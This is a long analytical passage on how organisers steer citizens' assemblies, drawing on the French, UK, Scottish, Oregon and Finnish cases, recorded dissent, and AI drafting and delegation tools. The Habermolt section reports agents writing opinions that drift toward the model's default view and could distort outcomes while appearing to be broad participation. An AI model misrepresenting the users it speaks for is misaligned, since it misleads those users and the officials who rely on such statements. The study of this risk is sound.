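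Members were never offered choices on some other subjects. The five themes concerned the demand for energy, which left little room for questions about supply. France gets much of its electricity from nuclear power, and Giraudet and colleagues report that the governance committee considered that issue settled because nuclear power already helped keep emissions low. Fourniau says the committee also ruled out climate adaptation and the role of local authorities as topics, because it read the government's letter as excluding both. Citizens had raised these subjects and wanted to explore them further, but the votes could not record this because members had nothing on these subjects to vote on.

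The committee also controlled much of the evidence. It did not act on several of the members' requests for particular speakers. Fourniau writes that the environment ministry built most of the initial information pack. Courant reports that a ministry representative had 50 minutes to address the whole assembly, while a speaker from a think tank that favoured shrinking the economy had five. About 3,400 contributions from the public went largely unread, though the members, who already had too much to read, were partly responsible.

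Members might have challenged more of these decisions if they had run their own meetings. Fourniau proposed giving them their own steering body, which could invite the governance committee when needed. His colleagues rejected the idea, some because they feared it would create leaders among the citizens. A vice-president of the CESE replied that governing the convention was the committee's job. Fourniau is describing the defeat of his own proposal, and he acknowledges that he relies heavily on his own material, but his account shows that the committee deliberately chose who would control the agenda.

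### Two judgements by the same observers

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers' input was significant but did not impair members' agency, creativity or freedom of choice, and that members kept full responsibility for the result. In an earlier working paper, however, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues emphasised a strong push for consensus that left little room for expressing dissent.

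The favourable conclusion rests mainly on the researchers' observations. At least 20 of them attended each session, and five followed the whole process. They saw members reject the carbon tax debate and the referendum against the wishes of people who had power over the agenda. They also judged that some measures, such as the speed limit, differed noticeably from what most experts had suggested, and that the ecocide proposal went beyond the government's request. Members would not have done these things if they had merely signed their organisers' report.

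The same researchers also saw experts push for some measures and discourage others. Facilitators sometimes, but not always, intervened to protect the members' view. One of the committee's co-chairs spoke as an expert, and one of the three guarantors, whose job was to watch over the convention's impartiality, gave personal opinions on measures. Giraudet and colleagues think the measures on buildings and on EU farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views. Members approved compulsory building renovation by 87.3 per cent and the farm policy blocks by 97 per cent or more, but a reader could not tell from these scores alone who had shaped the measures.

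A survey at the last session offers some support for the favourable conclusion, but less than Giraudet and colleagues suggest. Of the 63 members who answered, 52 said that facilitators had helped to clarify their intentions, and 42 said the same of the legal and technical advisers. Giraudet and colleagues say that organisers and experts played a limited role in proposing measures that members hadn't thought of. Yet 27 of the 63 said that outside experts had proposed such measures, and 16 said that the advisers had. Only about two in five members answered, and those who felt ignored may have been less willing to respond.

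Giraudet and colleagues observed that facilitators systematically tried to avoid conflict and preferred to seek agreement rather than hold interim votes, though on rare occasions they asked for a show of hands. Courant found that tables had no facilitators of their own and that in some conversations the most vocal people talked to each other while others looked at their phones. Seeking agreement helped the 150 members, who began as strangers, to trust one another and finish a very demanding task. But it left little record of disagreement, so it is difficult to know whether objectors had changed their minds or only stopped objecting.

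The two judgements are compatible, because members can be free to reject a text and still approve one that others have shifted. Giraudet and colleagues asked who was responsible for the report, which is a separate question from whether the organisers steered it. Members had real chances to refuse, and used some of them, so it is fair to hold them responsible for what they adopted. The evidence suggests that members could resist pressure on subjects they already cared about, such as the carbon tax. There is much weaker evidence that they could do so on the details of measures that a lawyer had reworded and most members had never discussed.

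The researchers were not fully independent of the organisers. Fourniau was one of the paper's co-authors, and the governance committee approved the study's ethics. The paper discloses both facts, and its many criticisms of the committee suggest that the researchers did not feel obliged to defend it. The researchers could not record most conversations at the tables, where the drafting began, and relied mostly on written notes. From the sixth session, the committee kept group discussions and drafting confidential to shield them from lobbying, which made it even harder for outsiders to trace a change to the person who made it.

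### Assemblies in the UK and Scotland

Climate Assembly UK met in 2020 with 108 members. Its format was broadly similar to that of the French convention, with three groups of 36 people covering travel, the home, what people buy, and food and land use (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). It produced over fifty recommendations. Unlike the French organisers, the British ones considered attitudes to climate change when selecting members, which made it less likely that people worried about the climate would be overrepresented.

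The British assembly relied more on options that experts had framed in advance, which members discussed and voted on, whereas the French convention asked members to propose measures themselves. Experts who write the options have an opportunity to steer members, but separate votes on prepared options can also reveal more about members' views than a single vote on a block of measures. In the votes on electricity, 95 per cent of British members supported offshore wind as part of the route to net zero (no more emissions than the country removes from the atmosphere), while only 34 per cent supported nuclear power. French members had no comparable vote on nuclear power, although they had written far more of their own report.

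British members could change the result by rejecting options and, towards the end, by adding recommendations on matters the options had missed. They approved many of the experts' options as presented. They could not choose the target, because Parliament had already legislated for net zero by 2050 and the assembly was asked how to reach it. Extinction Rebellion, the protest movement whose demand for a citizens' assembly had helped create interest in the idea, wanted 2025. The official evaluation criticised the assembly's scope as too broad for the time available. Dividing members between topics made the workload manageable but, as in France, it meant that most of them had not studied the evidence behind any given recommendation.

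The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which reported in 2021, began by asking its members a much more open question about what kind of country they wanted to build. An open question gives a convener less control over the answer, but it leaves more work for the people who turn a hundred members' hopes into recommendations. The Scottish Government's research report found that large majorities agreed with the final recommendations, but also that the division of roles among the organisers was unclear. This matters for steering even if every organiser acted in good faith. If nobody is certain who decides on the evidence, the agenda or the wording, a member who objects doesn't know whom to ask, and a researcher can't easily tell who made the decision.

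The Scottish researchers also measured the quality of facilitation, which is useful because a facilitator who lets two people dominate a table can distort its results before anyone writes a draft. These measurements do not cover the later summarising of the discussion, and the approval figures cover only the finished recommendations. Neither can be used to trace a sentence back to its source. It is therefore harder in Scotland than in France to separate what members changed from what they approved unchanged or never saw.

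### The missing comparison

To measure steering, a researcher would have to compare the text that members approved with the text they would have written without the organisers' influence, and that second text does not exist. Observers can see an expert promote a measure that later appears in the report, but the members might have included it anyway. Observers also cannot tell whether members would have taken up a subject that is missing from the report.

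The French decision to leave nuclear power off the agenda shows how hard it is to know what members would otherwise have recommended. They might have backed new reactors, called for closing the old ones, or split so badly that they recommended nothing. The British vote is weak evidence of what they would have done, because it came from different people with different information, in a country that relies less on nuclear power. The two assemblies were also not entirely independent. Fourniau notes that the European Climate Foundation, headed by one of the French committee's co-chairs, helped to fund Climate Assembly UK and paid two people who worked on the French convention.

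Measuring opinions before and after an assembly does not solve the problem. At the first session in France, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax. At the last session, 57 per cent of 105 voters supported waiting five years before discussing any increase. The angry interruption at the second session may have changed people's minds, or they may have learned more about the tax's effects on poorer households. The questions and the people who answered them also differed. Giraudet and colleagues count the removal of the tax from the agenda as evidence of members' independence, but it also shows that members can steer one another, since a few of them had ended debate on a policy that slightly more than half of those surveyed had supported.

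The researchers may have contributed to that episode. During the interruption, one member cited their questionnaire as proof of a hidden plan to make the convention endorse the tax. The researchers reviewed it, recognised that a few questions could seem biased, and rewrote them.

The random assignment of members to thematic groups does not isolate the advisers' influence, because each group had its own subject as well as its own advisers. If two similar groups had worked on housing with different advisers, differences between their measures would have been evidence of that influence.

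It is also unclear what an unsteered assembly would be, since someone has to set a question, book speakers and decide when to vote. Two researchers whom Fourniau quotes think that the French convention would have failed completely without external structure, and they may be right. The useful comparisons are therefore between particular choices, such as voting by block or by measure, or putting nuclear power on the agenda or leaving it off. The French committee made each choice once, for everyone, so observers could record what followed but could not compare it with the alternative.

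## Minority reports and recorded dissent

Outside readers have a better chance of spotting an organiser's influence if members who disagreed with a text can say so in the same document. The best-known way is a minority report, a statement of dissenting views that appears with the text the group adopted. Many groups publish less detail about dissent. In Oregon, a small committee writes an explanation of each state ballot measure for voters, and at least three members have to approve it. According to Justia's *2019 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2019), if a member does not agree, the explanation shows "only that the member dissents", so voters don't learn what the member objected to.

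### Forms of recorded dissent

The table lists four fuller forms, from weakest to strongest, with typical arrangements for each.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can trigger it | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares beside each item | Nobody; the organiser counts votes | Nobody needs to; it is automatic | The organiser, by choosing the possible answers |
| Anonymous reasons for opposing | Each opponent | Anyone who votes no | The organiser or mediator, who sorts and shortens the reasons |
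| Paired arguments for and against | Members on each side | The convener, through the format | The whole group, often with professional help |
| Separate statement | The dissenters | Any dissenter, if the rules allow it | The dissenters, usually within a length limit |

Vote shares take little effort to record and don't depend on a dissenter volunteering to write. According to the Scottish Government, the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland reported 60 recommendations with majority support, 58 of them with more than 75 per cent. A reader can tell that the other two were more contested, but not why.

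Members who vote against a recommendation could each add an anonymous reason, such as "schools aren't ready for this", and the organiser could publish these under the result. An AI system can also pass on objections during the discussion. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes one that receives private messages from members who hesitate to disagree openly, rewrites them and presents them to the group as its own view. This protects the member who objected, but the others can't tell whether the objection comes from one person or several.

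Hiding who wrote a dissent does not necessarily make dissenters comfortable. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 participants. When an AI relayed messages from minority members, they participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The AI's own counterarguments improved satisfaction and made discussions more balanced. Perhaps it hurts more to see one's own point relayed and then ignored. But a record of dissent should exclude counterarguments that no member holds, since readers would learn the AI's views and not the group's.

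Separate statements give dissenters the most control. A US commission's *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* let any voting member write one, provided they give their name and affiliation and explain why they voted against a specific recommendation. The commission attaches the statement to its report as an appendix. Each statement is limited to one page, however many members sign it.

Citizens' assemblies rarely have rules this clear. *Draft citizens’ assembly standards for comment* calls for a minority report "where relevant" but does not specify who decides when it is relevant. DemocracyNext's steps for drafting and voting do not include a minority report, although its 75 to 80 per cent threshold would let recommendations pass even if a fifth or more of the members opposed all of them.

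### The French convention on the end of life

France's second national citizens' convention met from December 2022 to April 2023, again at the CESE. The prime minister asked its 184 members, chosen by lot, whether the framework for end-of-life care suited the situations people face or should change. They spent 27 days on the question. Since 2016, French law had allowed doctors to sedate some dying patients until death. The main dispute was over "active assistance in dying", which covers assisted suicide (patients take a lethal drug themselves) and euthanasia (someone else gives it to them).

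The convention's organisers accepted early on that members would not agree about assisted dying. According to an insider's account in La Grande Conversation's *Deux conventions citoyennes* (2023), they considered a separate minority report or an annex of dissenting opinions, as France's national ethics committee had published in the past. Members quickly dismissed the idea, saying that they all belonged to the convention on equal terms and that its final text should reflect their diversity. This is a good reason, but supporters of assisted dying outnumbered opponents by about three to one, so the members who rejected a minority report may not have been the ones who would have written it.

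The final report (CESE, 2025) records dissent in vote tables, paired chapters and statements by groups of like-minded members.

| Question | Yes | No | Opposed to any assisted dying | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should end-of-life care improve? | 97% | 3% | Not an option | 0% |
| Should assisted dying be available? | 76% | 23% | Not an option | 1% |
| Should it be available with conditions? | 71% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
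| Should it be available without conditions? | 22% | 65% | 13% | 0% |

The extra column let opponents vote on the details without appearing to accept the principle, but it also made the opposition look smaller than it was. Opponents could also sincerely answer "no" to the last two questions, and many presumably did, since only 13 or 14 per cent chose the column when 23 per cent had opposed assisted dying outright. Opponents also had reason to support safeguards. On whether a patient who has asked for assisted suicide may change their mind until the end, 85 per cent voted yes and only 10 per cent chose the "opposed" column. Unless many opponents skipped that vote, some must have voted yes, so a politician who quoted the 85 per cent as support for assisted suicide would be counting people who had voted against it.

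The tables also include proposals that failed. One would have extended the provisions on access to palliative care to minors. According to its text, the proposals had left the subject out even though 56 per cent had been in favour. It received 61 per cent, and proposals on care needed more than 66 per cent, but readers of the tables can at least see that most members wanted it.

The paired chapters explain why members supported or opposed assisted dying. Opponents gave five main arguments, including the danger to vulnerable people and to an already strained health service. The introduction to their chapter adds that some members saw these as points to watch if assisted dying became available. This addition is probably accurate, but it presents reasons for rejecting a reform as advice on how to carry it out.

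Opponents had more freedom in their group statement. Members had formed opinion groups halfway through the convention, and the report contains eight group statements, beginning with the opponents'. Their group challenged the framing, arguing that France should tackle the problem "in the right order" by fully applying the existing law before considering a new one. It also complained that some arguments for assisted dying had so little nuance that they risked sounding like activism. A joint text would probably have left out both points.

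Treating the groups equally could have misled readers about their size. The group that wanted only euthanasia got three pages, as many as the opponents, although just 3 per cent of members chose that option. The report deals with this by printing the relevant vote shares at the top of each statement.

Members did not have complete control over these texts. Facilitators ran the working groups, and three professional reviewers (a lawyer, a doctor and an official from the social affairs inspectorate) assisted the convention. The document's layout may also lead hurried readers to miss details of the dissent. The one-page manifesto at the front says that a majority favoured assisted dying and mentions a range of opinions, but the opponents' numbers and reasons first appear in the summary.

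### Whether opponents approved the French report

The convention adopted its report with 92 per cent of the vote, according to CESE. Even if all the others were opponents of assisted dying, about two-thirds of the opponents must have approved the report, assuming that the same people voted on assisted dying and on the report. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said with some exaggeration that all the members had wanted to adopt the report, including the minority, who felt that they had contributed to it.

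The space opponents received in the report seems to have helped persuade them to approve it. In an account published by CESE, the guarantors who watched over the convention quote an opponent who thanked the others for "leaving us half the space in the final report". She overstated the opponents' share, since they had half of the paired chapters but only one of the eight group statements. Opponents may also have approved the report because it contained 65 proposals for better care, which nearly everyone wanted, and because after 27 days together they were reluctant to vote against other members' work.

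Opposition to assisted dying persisted as the text took shape, even though pressure to agree might have reduced it. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fin de vie* reports that in a February 2023 vote, with 167 members present, 75 per cent were for assisted dying and 19 per cent against. By the final vote, support had barely changed and opposition had risen to 23 per cent, mostly because fewer people were undecided. After the February vote, the CESE had promised to keep every shade of opinion in the final document. That promise may have made it easier for members to take the minority position, though differences in attendance may also explain some of the change.

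### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of voters studies a state ballot measure and writes a Citizens' Statement for the official voters' pamphlet. The Oregon Legislature describes a four-day process in which panelists, who receive roughly an average day's wage, question advocates from both sides and independent experts. They then write the statement together and vote on its information and phrasing.

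*CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021) shows how the format worked for Measure 74, a 2010 proposal on the supply of medical marijuana. A majority of the panel listed key findings, with the number of panelists who agreed with each. Separate statements argued for and against the measure. One key finding was that the measure's language lacked clarity on regulation, while the statement in favour said it introduced additional regulations and control. Both could be true, since a law can add rules and word them badly. But a voter who read only the supporters' statement would not have learned about the unclear wording, and one who read only the finding might have assumed that the measure contained no new rules.

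Because the format reserves space for both sides, no panelist has to demand a dissent or persuade the others to allow it. *ORS 250.141* (Oregon Public Law) allows people designated to take part in the review to comment on the key findings, but the panel keeps control of the wording and decides whether to adjust it. The secretary of state decides the statements' size and their place in the pamphlet, which affects how easily voters will find them, but must set them clearly apart from other arguments.

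Researchers observed two of the 2010 panels, interviewed panelists and staff, and studied the transcripts, which allowed a more direct check of the statements than satisfaction surveys can provide. According to the *2010 Oregon Legislative Report on CIR* (2021), the statements included almost all the key arguments from the meetings and contained no gross errors. This is good evidence that citizens can write accurate summaries of a dispute in a few days. It does not show that the paired format was responsible, since no panel wrote a single joint text for comparison.

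### What dissenters can and cannot catch

Dissenters can tell readers what the main text played down or left out, as the group for medical marijuana did in Oregon. They can also criticise the process, which is hard to do in a text that everyone has to approve. In Ireland, three members of the parliamentary committee that considered the 2017 assembly's recommendations on abortion refused to sign its report. Shortly afterwards they published their own, which made wide-ranging criticisms of the committee's work and called for a new citizens' assembly on alternatives to abortion (The Irish Times' *New citizens’ assembly sought by three members of Eighth committee*). Even readers who disagreed with the three members could learn from their report which parts of the process were in dispute.

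But those three were politicians, who are used to writing statements and getting them into the news. An assembly member who objects to a clause on the last afternoon may have only an hour before leaving and no experience of drafting. Organisers can help by setting aside time and providing a writer, though that writer could also steer the wording.

Dissenters also have to notice the problem. The French opponents of assisted dying knew they opposed it, however the statement was worded. But if a draft changed a member's "should" to "may", the choice blindness experiments suggest that many would not notice. Minority reports are therefore probably better at exposing disagreement over conclusions than small distortions that nobody wanted.

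It also helps if dissenters can find one another. French members spent several sessions in their opinion groups, where they could discover that others shared a doubt and work out how to express it. Participants who deal only with an AI mediator don't know whether anyone else objected. A person who wrongly believes everyone else is content may decide a dissent is not worth writing.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models covered minority views less well, so if an AI drafter summarises the objections, that summary may be worse than the rest of the text. A convener could ask dissenters to approve the summary of their own views. This would at least be easier than checking a whole report, because the summary is short and covers something they care about.

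### A weaker message or a more credible one

Organisers reasonably worry that published dissent will weaken the group's message. A minister who dislikes a recommendation can quote the minority report and ignore the majority, and a long list of positions can leave a willing government unsure what to do. The French convention put forward 19 models for access to assisted dying. Members rated them out of 5, and two tied on 3.33. Jean-Noël Jourdan, a member of the convention, later told the Assemblée nationale that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on one position. He then described a conviction they did share, so the convention still had a message, though a less simple one than a single recommendation.

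Readers have more reason to believe in agreement when members had an easy way to disagree. Suppose a reader thinks that a group statement is as likely to be distorted as faithful, and that someone publishes a dissent 40 per cent of the time when the statement is distorted and 10 per cent of the time when it is faithful. The chance of distortion then falls from 50 to 40 per cent if no dissent appears, and rises to 80 per cent if one does. If members could not publish a dissent at all, the reader could learn nothing from its absence.

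The benefit depends on how observant members are. If a distorted statement led to a dissent only 15 per cent of the time, silence would lower the chance of distortion only to 49 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) A convener who advertises that nobody dissented should therefore also show that members had the time and information to find something wrong.

The argument that recorded dissent makes agreement more credible to readers is plausible but not yet proven. Neither the French convention nor the 2010 Oregon evaluation compared the trust of people who saw the dissent with that of people who did not, and some readers may take any dissent as a sign of failure. A direct test would show similar readers the same recommendations with vote shares, with a minority statement or with neither, and then ask how much they trusted the group. The French vote does offer some evidence that members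 who disagree will approve a report that includes their reasons.

### Blending dissent into one text

AI mediators usually blend dissent into the group statement. Suppose four members of a group want votes at 16, and the fifth is opposed because schools teach too little about politics. After reading the fifth member's critique, the mediator might write, "We support votes at 16, provided that schools teach politics better." All five might approve this. An outside reader would then think the group shared a condition that four members never asked for, and would not learn that the fifth might still be opposed.

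According to Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine's revised statements give minority critiques more weight than the minority's share of the group. This benefits dissenters because it changes the text that everyone adopts, whereas a majority can publish a minority report as an appendix without changing anything else. A member who mainly wants a better recommendation may gain more from a condition in the main text than from a page of appended objections.

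Blending objections into a group statement removes information readers need to judge it. They can't tell whether a polite sentence reflects a compromise that satisfied the objector, or whether one person objected or half the group did. Smoother text also makes it harder to see where the mediator decided how to present an objection.

A convener can both revise a statement in response to critiques and publish the dissent that remains. After the revision, the mediator could ask each critic whether the new text settles their objection. Any remaining objection would be published with the statement, in the critic's own words and with the number of members who shared it. The mediator would then have more reason to address the substance of a critique, since the objection would still be published after a cosmetic change. In a group of five, the others might guess who wrote an objection, so critics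 would need the option of staying silent. In a group of 1,000, somebody would have to sort hundreds of remaining objections, and participants would need to check that work too.

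## AI drafting in working assemblies and approval by AI representatives

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments approved statements that no authority planned to use. But in Finland, two ministries received a statement that a citizens' assembly had prepared with some help from a language model. Researchers from the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute ran the assembly, called the Citizens' Assembly on Energy, in January and February 2025. The organisers selected its 54 members from volunteers in a random sample. The members met online for two evenings and in Helsinki for two weekends. Their task was to describe Finland's energy system and recommend ways to influence how households use energy.

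### ChatGPT in the Finnish energy assembly

The organisers used a paid version of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, according to their report, *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025). They ran most of the prompts themselves, and the small-group moderators ran the rest.

| Material | ChatGPT's task | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The government's climate plan | Summarise it for members | Researchers chose one version and added details |
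| Members' questions on the energy system | Reduce all groups' questions to nine | The host put them to the experts |
| Members' questions on energy advice | Reduce each group's questions to two | Members could choose only which to ask first |
| 27 factual claims by members | Group them and reduce them to ten at most | Members edited them and voted for eight |
| Over 120 draft recommendations by members | Group them by topic | Members merged and edited them, then adopted 22 |

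Members had far more control over the statement than over the questions. ChatGPT gave nearly every group the same questions on energy advice, so the experts' answers were narrow in scope. The organisers also noticed that the first set of nine questions left out critical ones, such as whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. On the second day, members wrote their own questions without AI, and the experts said afterwards that these had put them in a difficult position.

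Several members complained that ChatGPT had made their questions "too general" or too similar, and some wanted to edit them. They could easily compare the new versions with the originals, which they had written minutes earlier, but the rules gave them no way to act on their objections. A later vote on the statement could not fix this, because the experts had already answered the milder questions.

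Members rated the usefulness of the questions at 7.9 out of 10 on the first day and 4.4 on the third, and ChatGPT condensed the questions on both days. They rated their own questions on the second day at 5.6, so AI can't fully explain the differences. Jäske and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's general style suited an introduction to the energy system better than the narrower topics that followed.

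### From grouped drafts to a unanimous vote

Members worked in small groups to check the condensed factual claims for relevance, reliability and clarity. A later fact-check of the eight claims they chose found only one that needed correcting. Editing took longer than the organisers had planned. At the end of that evening, members rated the claims 4.7 and moderators rated them 3.6 on a scale from 0 (unfinished) to 10 (finished). One moderator reported that members found logical errors in other groups' final versions and could have used another round.

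For the recommendations, ChatGPT only sorted members' drafts under headings, which leaves less room for distortion than rewriting them, but the choice of headings can still steer the result. For the drafts on the climate plan, the organisers, rather than the members or the model, set four headings in advance in the prompt, three for measures from the plan and one for "other recommendations". The final statement keeps this structure, and only two recommendations appear under "other". The organisers' choice was reasonable because the ministries wanted advice on those measures.

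Members voted on each recommendation on paper and then approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands. In a survey at the end of the same meeting, they rated the usefulness of the final recommendations at 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. With a spread that wide, some members must have rated them below the midpoint, though a few may have misread the scale. Unanimous approval evidently did not mean that everyone thought highly of the text.

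The statement's introduction says that members wrote the text entirely themselves and that AI condensed the questions and grouped the draft claims and recommendations. It does not mention that ChatGPT also shortened the list of claims and summarised the climate plan. The University of Turku's English account, *What is it about?*, calls the statement collectively authored and does not mention AI. These omissions are small, since members reworked the claims afterwards, but outside readers depend on such descriptions. Members may not have seen the finished introduction before they voted, because it reports the result of the vote.

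The organisers had the original contributions, which moderators had typed into a shared spreadsheet. Their report includes the prompts and the final statement but not the 27 claims or the draft recommendations, so readers can't check what was lost from one stage to the next. It includes the instruction to group the claims but not the one to shorten the list.

Jäske and colleagues evaluated their own event, but they are frank about its faults. They conclude that organisers should return AI output to the people whose contributions went into it, with enough time to restore any radical ideas, marginal views and critical questions the model may have dropped. They want this done during the deliberation, because individual feedback collected afterwards can't change the text.

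### A randomised experiment

The Finnish assembly had no comparison group, and its topics changed from day to day. Several of the same researchers then ran a randomised experiment in spring 2026. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, an abstract by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether AI was used in learning about the topic and whether it was used in bringing different viewpoints together, which produced four conditions: both uses, either one alone, or neither. Comparing these conditions can show, for example, whether AI does more harm or good in bringing viewpoints together than in learning.

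The abstract describes the design but gives no results. Surveys before and after the discussions measure knowledge, attitudes and trust, and students also rate the discussion and its outcome. These measures can show whether students think better of a text that AI helped produce, but not whether the text is faithful. As in the charity study, the strength of the evidence will also depend on the number of groups. With eight students per group, for example, each condition would have only 12 or 13 groups.

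### Ideas that human drafters missed

An assembly can also use AI to check a text that its members wrote. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 19 undergraduates spent three days writing recommendations for campus sustainability. They drafted on paper, commented on one another's drafts, consulted experts and revised. Of the 29 recommendations, 16 reached the required 80 per cent support. The researchers who organised the assembly recorded it with personal microphones.

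In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used an OpenAI model to find 488 suggestions in the transcripts. They manually reviewed the 100 that were furthest in meaning from any final recommendation. Most were general priorities or overlapped with the adopted text, but 13 were practical ideas that the recommendations had missed.

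Omission is therefore not unique to AI drafting. It is hard to say how serious these 13 omissions were, because the researchers decided what counted as overlooked, and members may have silently rejected some of the ideas. Members could have settled this if they had received the list before the final vote. Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose developing the method into a live tool. Only the researchers can check the list against the full transcripts, which they keep private to protect the students.

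People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* notes that many AI tools for interpreting the results of online participation are visible only to administrators. Participants can't see or ratify the summaries these tools produce, although an official may rely on them.

### The skills that members practise by drafting

The DemocracyNext paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that conveners should not judge an assembly by its recommendations alone, because members also practise abilities that democracy needs. The paper calls these abilities "deliberative muscles" because they weaken without use. One is collaboration, the ability to move from individual reasoning to a shared judgement. Members exercise it when they work out together what they have said and what follows from it. If a language model turns the transcripts into themes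 and the organiser presents these as "what you said", members skip that work. Practitioners describe the result as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own outputs.

The paper borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if the user's ability remains after the tool is gone, as mental arithmetic does after practice with an abacus, and competitive if the ability declines. On this basis, Chwalisz and colleagues see almost no drawback to automating transcription, translation or scheduling. Automating a first summary or a filtered list of questions has a real drawback, which may be acceptable if members get the result back to examine. But they argue that handing over the interpretation itself defeats the assembly's purpose.

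This argument also applies to ratification, because people who have argued over a sentence know which alternatives they rejected and why, so they can more easily notice when someone changes it. One Finnish moderator wondered whether members would write less carefully if they thought of their text as raw material for AI, though no member said so.

The reply is that drafting takes time members could spend on discussion. In *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues call producing statements cumbersome, especially in larger assemblies. Members may not learn much about democracy from an afternoon of merging duplicate proposals, and members of large assemblies draft only a small part of the text anyway. Chwalisz and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that a calculator may weaken mental arithmetic but make more advanced mathematics accessible, and that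 giving up some tasks could similarly make room for other skills.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of these tools have undergone Krakauer's test, so they mostly reason about likely effects. In Finland, moderators agreed that AI had saved time on some tasks but were unsure what else it had added, and the factual claims needed more editing than planned. Nobody measured whether members used the time saved for better discussion, or whether they became better or worse at drafting.

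The Finnish questions also show why the details of a procedure matter more than the type of task. Chwalisz and colleagues list using AI to filter members' questions for experts among the complementary uses. In Finland, this use drew the most complaints, in sessions where members could not change the result. Sorting the recommendations went better, and members did the merging and rewriting themselves.

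### Habermolt and approval by default

On the Habermolt platform, AI agents deliberate for their users, who need not draft, discuss or vote. Low and colleagues opened it to the public and studied how people used it. Each agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on their views as its memory. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one. The platform applies the Schulze method to all the agents' rankings to pick the winning statement. If a user asks their agent to join a particular deliberation, it first interviews them on the topic.

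Users can edit their agent's notes, opinion, ranking or statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner, with no rounds or final vote. Low and colleagues call this "lazy consensus". When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier ranking, where it stays until the other agents next become active.

This rule can produce a winner that almost nobody has considered. Suppose one agent has ranked four statements A, B, C, D and another has ranked them D, C, B, A. A third agent joins, adds statement E and ranks it first. The platform changes the earlier rankings to A, B, E, C, D and D, C, E, B, A. E now beats each of the other statements by two votes to one, although neither of the first two agents has assessed it, let alone their users. The agents can correct this later, but in the meantime the platform shows E as the consensus. (The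 example is invented.)

The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were also suspiciously similar. Low and colleagues compared embeddings of opinions within each deliberation and found an average similarity of 0.745 for these opinions and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic (1 is the closest possible match). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may hold more varied views. Still, the pattern suggests that the language model's usual answer sometimes replaced what the user thought.

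Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, across ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statement represented each user better, using the notes and opinion of that user's agent. Habermolt's statements won 62 per cent of clear verdicts from one judge and 93 per cent from the other against statements that a model had written in a single step. The judges disagreed even more about a version written to be specific, which won 26 per cent with the first judge and 87 per cent with the second. No user took part in this test. If an agent's notes were wrong, a statement that matched them would score well and still misrepresent the person.

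People could correct such errors, but of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Even a correction that reaches the agent's notes changes only future contributions. The user has to find and fix similar mistakes in past deliberations one by one, which takes more work the more active the agent has been.

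Habermolt does well on two of the three conditions for catching steering. A user who dislikes the winning text can propose another or change their ranking, and the result updates at once. This gives users more power than participants had over the Habermas Machine's drafts. But users can't notice a distortion in a text they haven't read, and they may not even know that their agent has joined a deliberation. Ratification is reduced to a standing right to object, with silence counted as support. Low and colleagues themselves warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort outcomes while giving the appearance of broad participation.

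Delegation gives many of these people a say they would not otherwise have had. The platform tries to bring users back with a weekly email about the action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. However, the model checks each action against the agent's notes, so it will miss mistakes in the notes themselves. A stricter version could treat each ranking as provisional until the user has read and approved the winning statement. This would require some of the attention that Habermolt was designed to save, but reading one paragraph takes much less time than writing an opinion, ranking several drafts and criticising the winner.

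## Participation-washing and the legitimacy that sign-off lends

Participation-washing is the use of people's involvement to make a decision look more participatory than it was. Habermolt's developers have worried about this, and the concern is older than their work. In the 1960s, critics of city planning complained about residents' committees that approved plans officials had already written. Ratification is open to this misuse because a convener can publish a figure such as "92 per cent in favour" whether or not the voters could have changed the text.

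### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and took most of her examples from it and other federal programmes. The last column of the table applies her categories to group statements.

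| Rung | Level | What citizens can do | Comparable role in a group statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Run the programme | Participants hire and dismiss the drafter |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto | A participants' committee decides the wording |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate under agreed rules | Participants and the drafter must agree on changes |
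| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials decide | Participants propose changes and the drafter chooses among them |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions | Participants comment, with no assurance of any effect |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Receive information | Participants receive the finished text |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Attend sessions meant to "cure" them | Facilitators work on participants' attitudes, not on the text |
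| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to a plan | Participants approve a text without knowing what matters about it |

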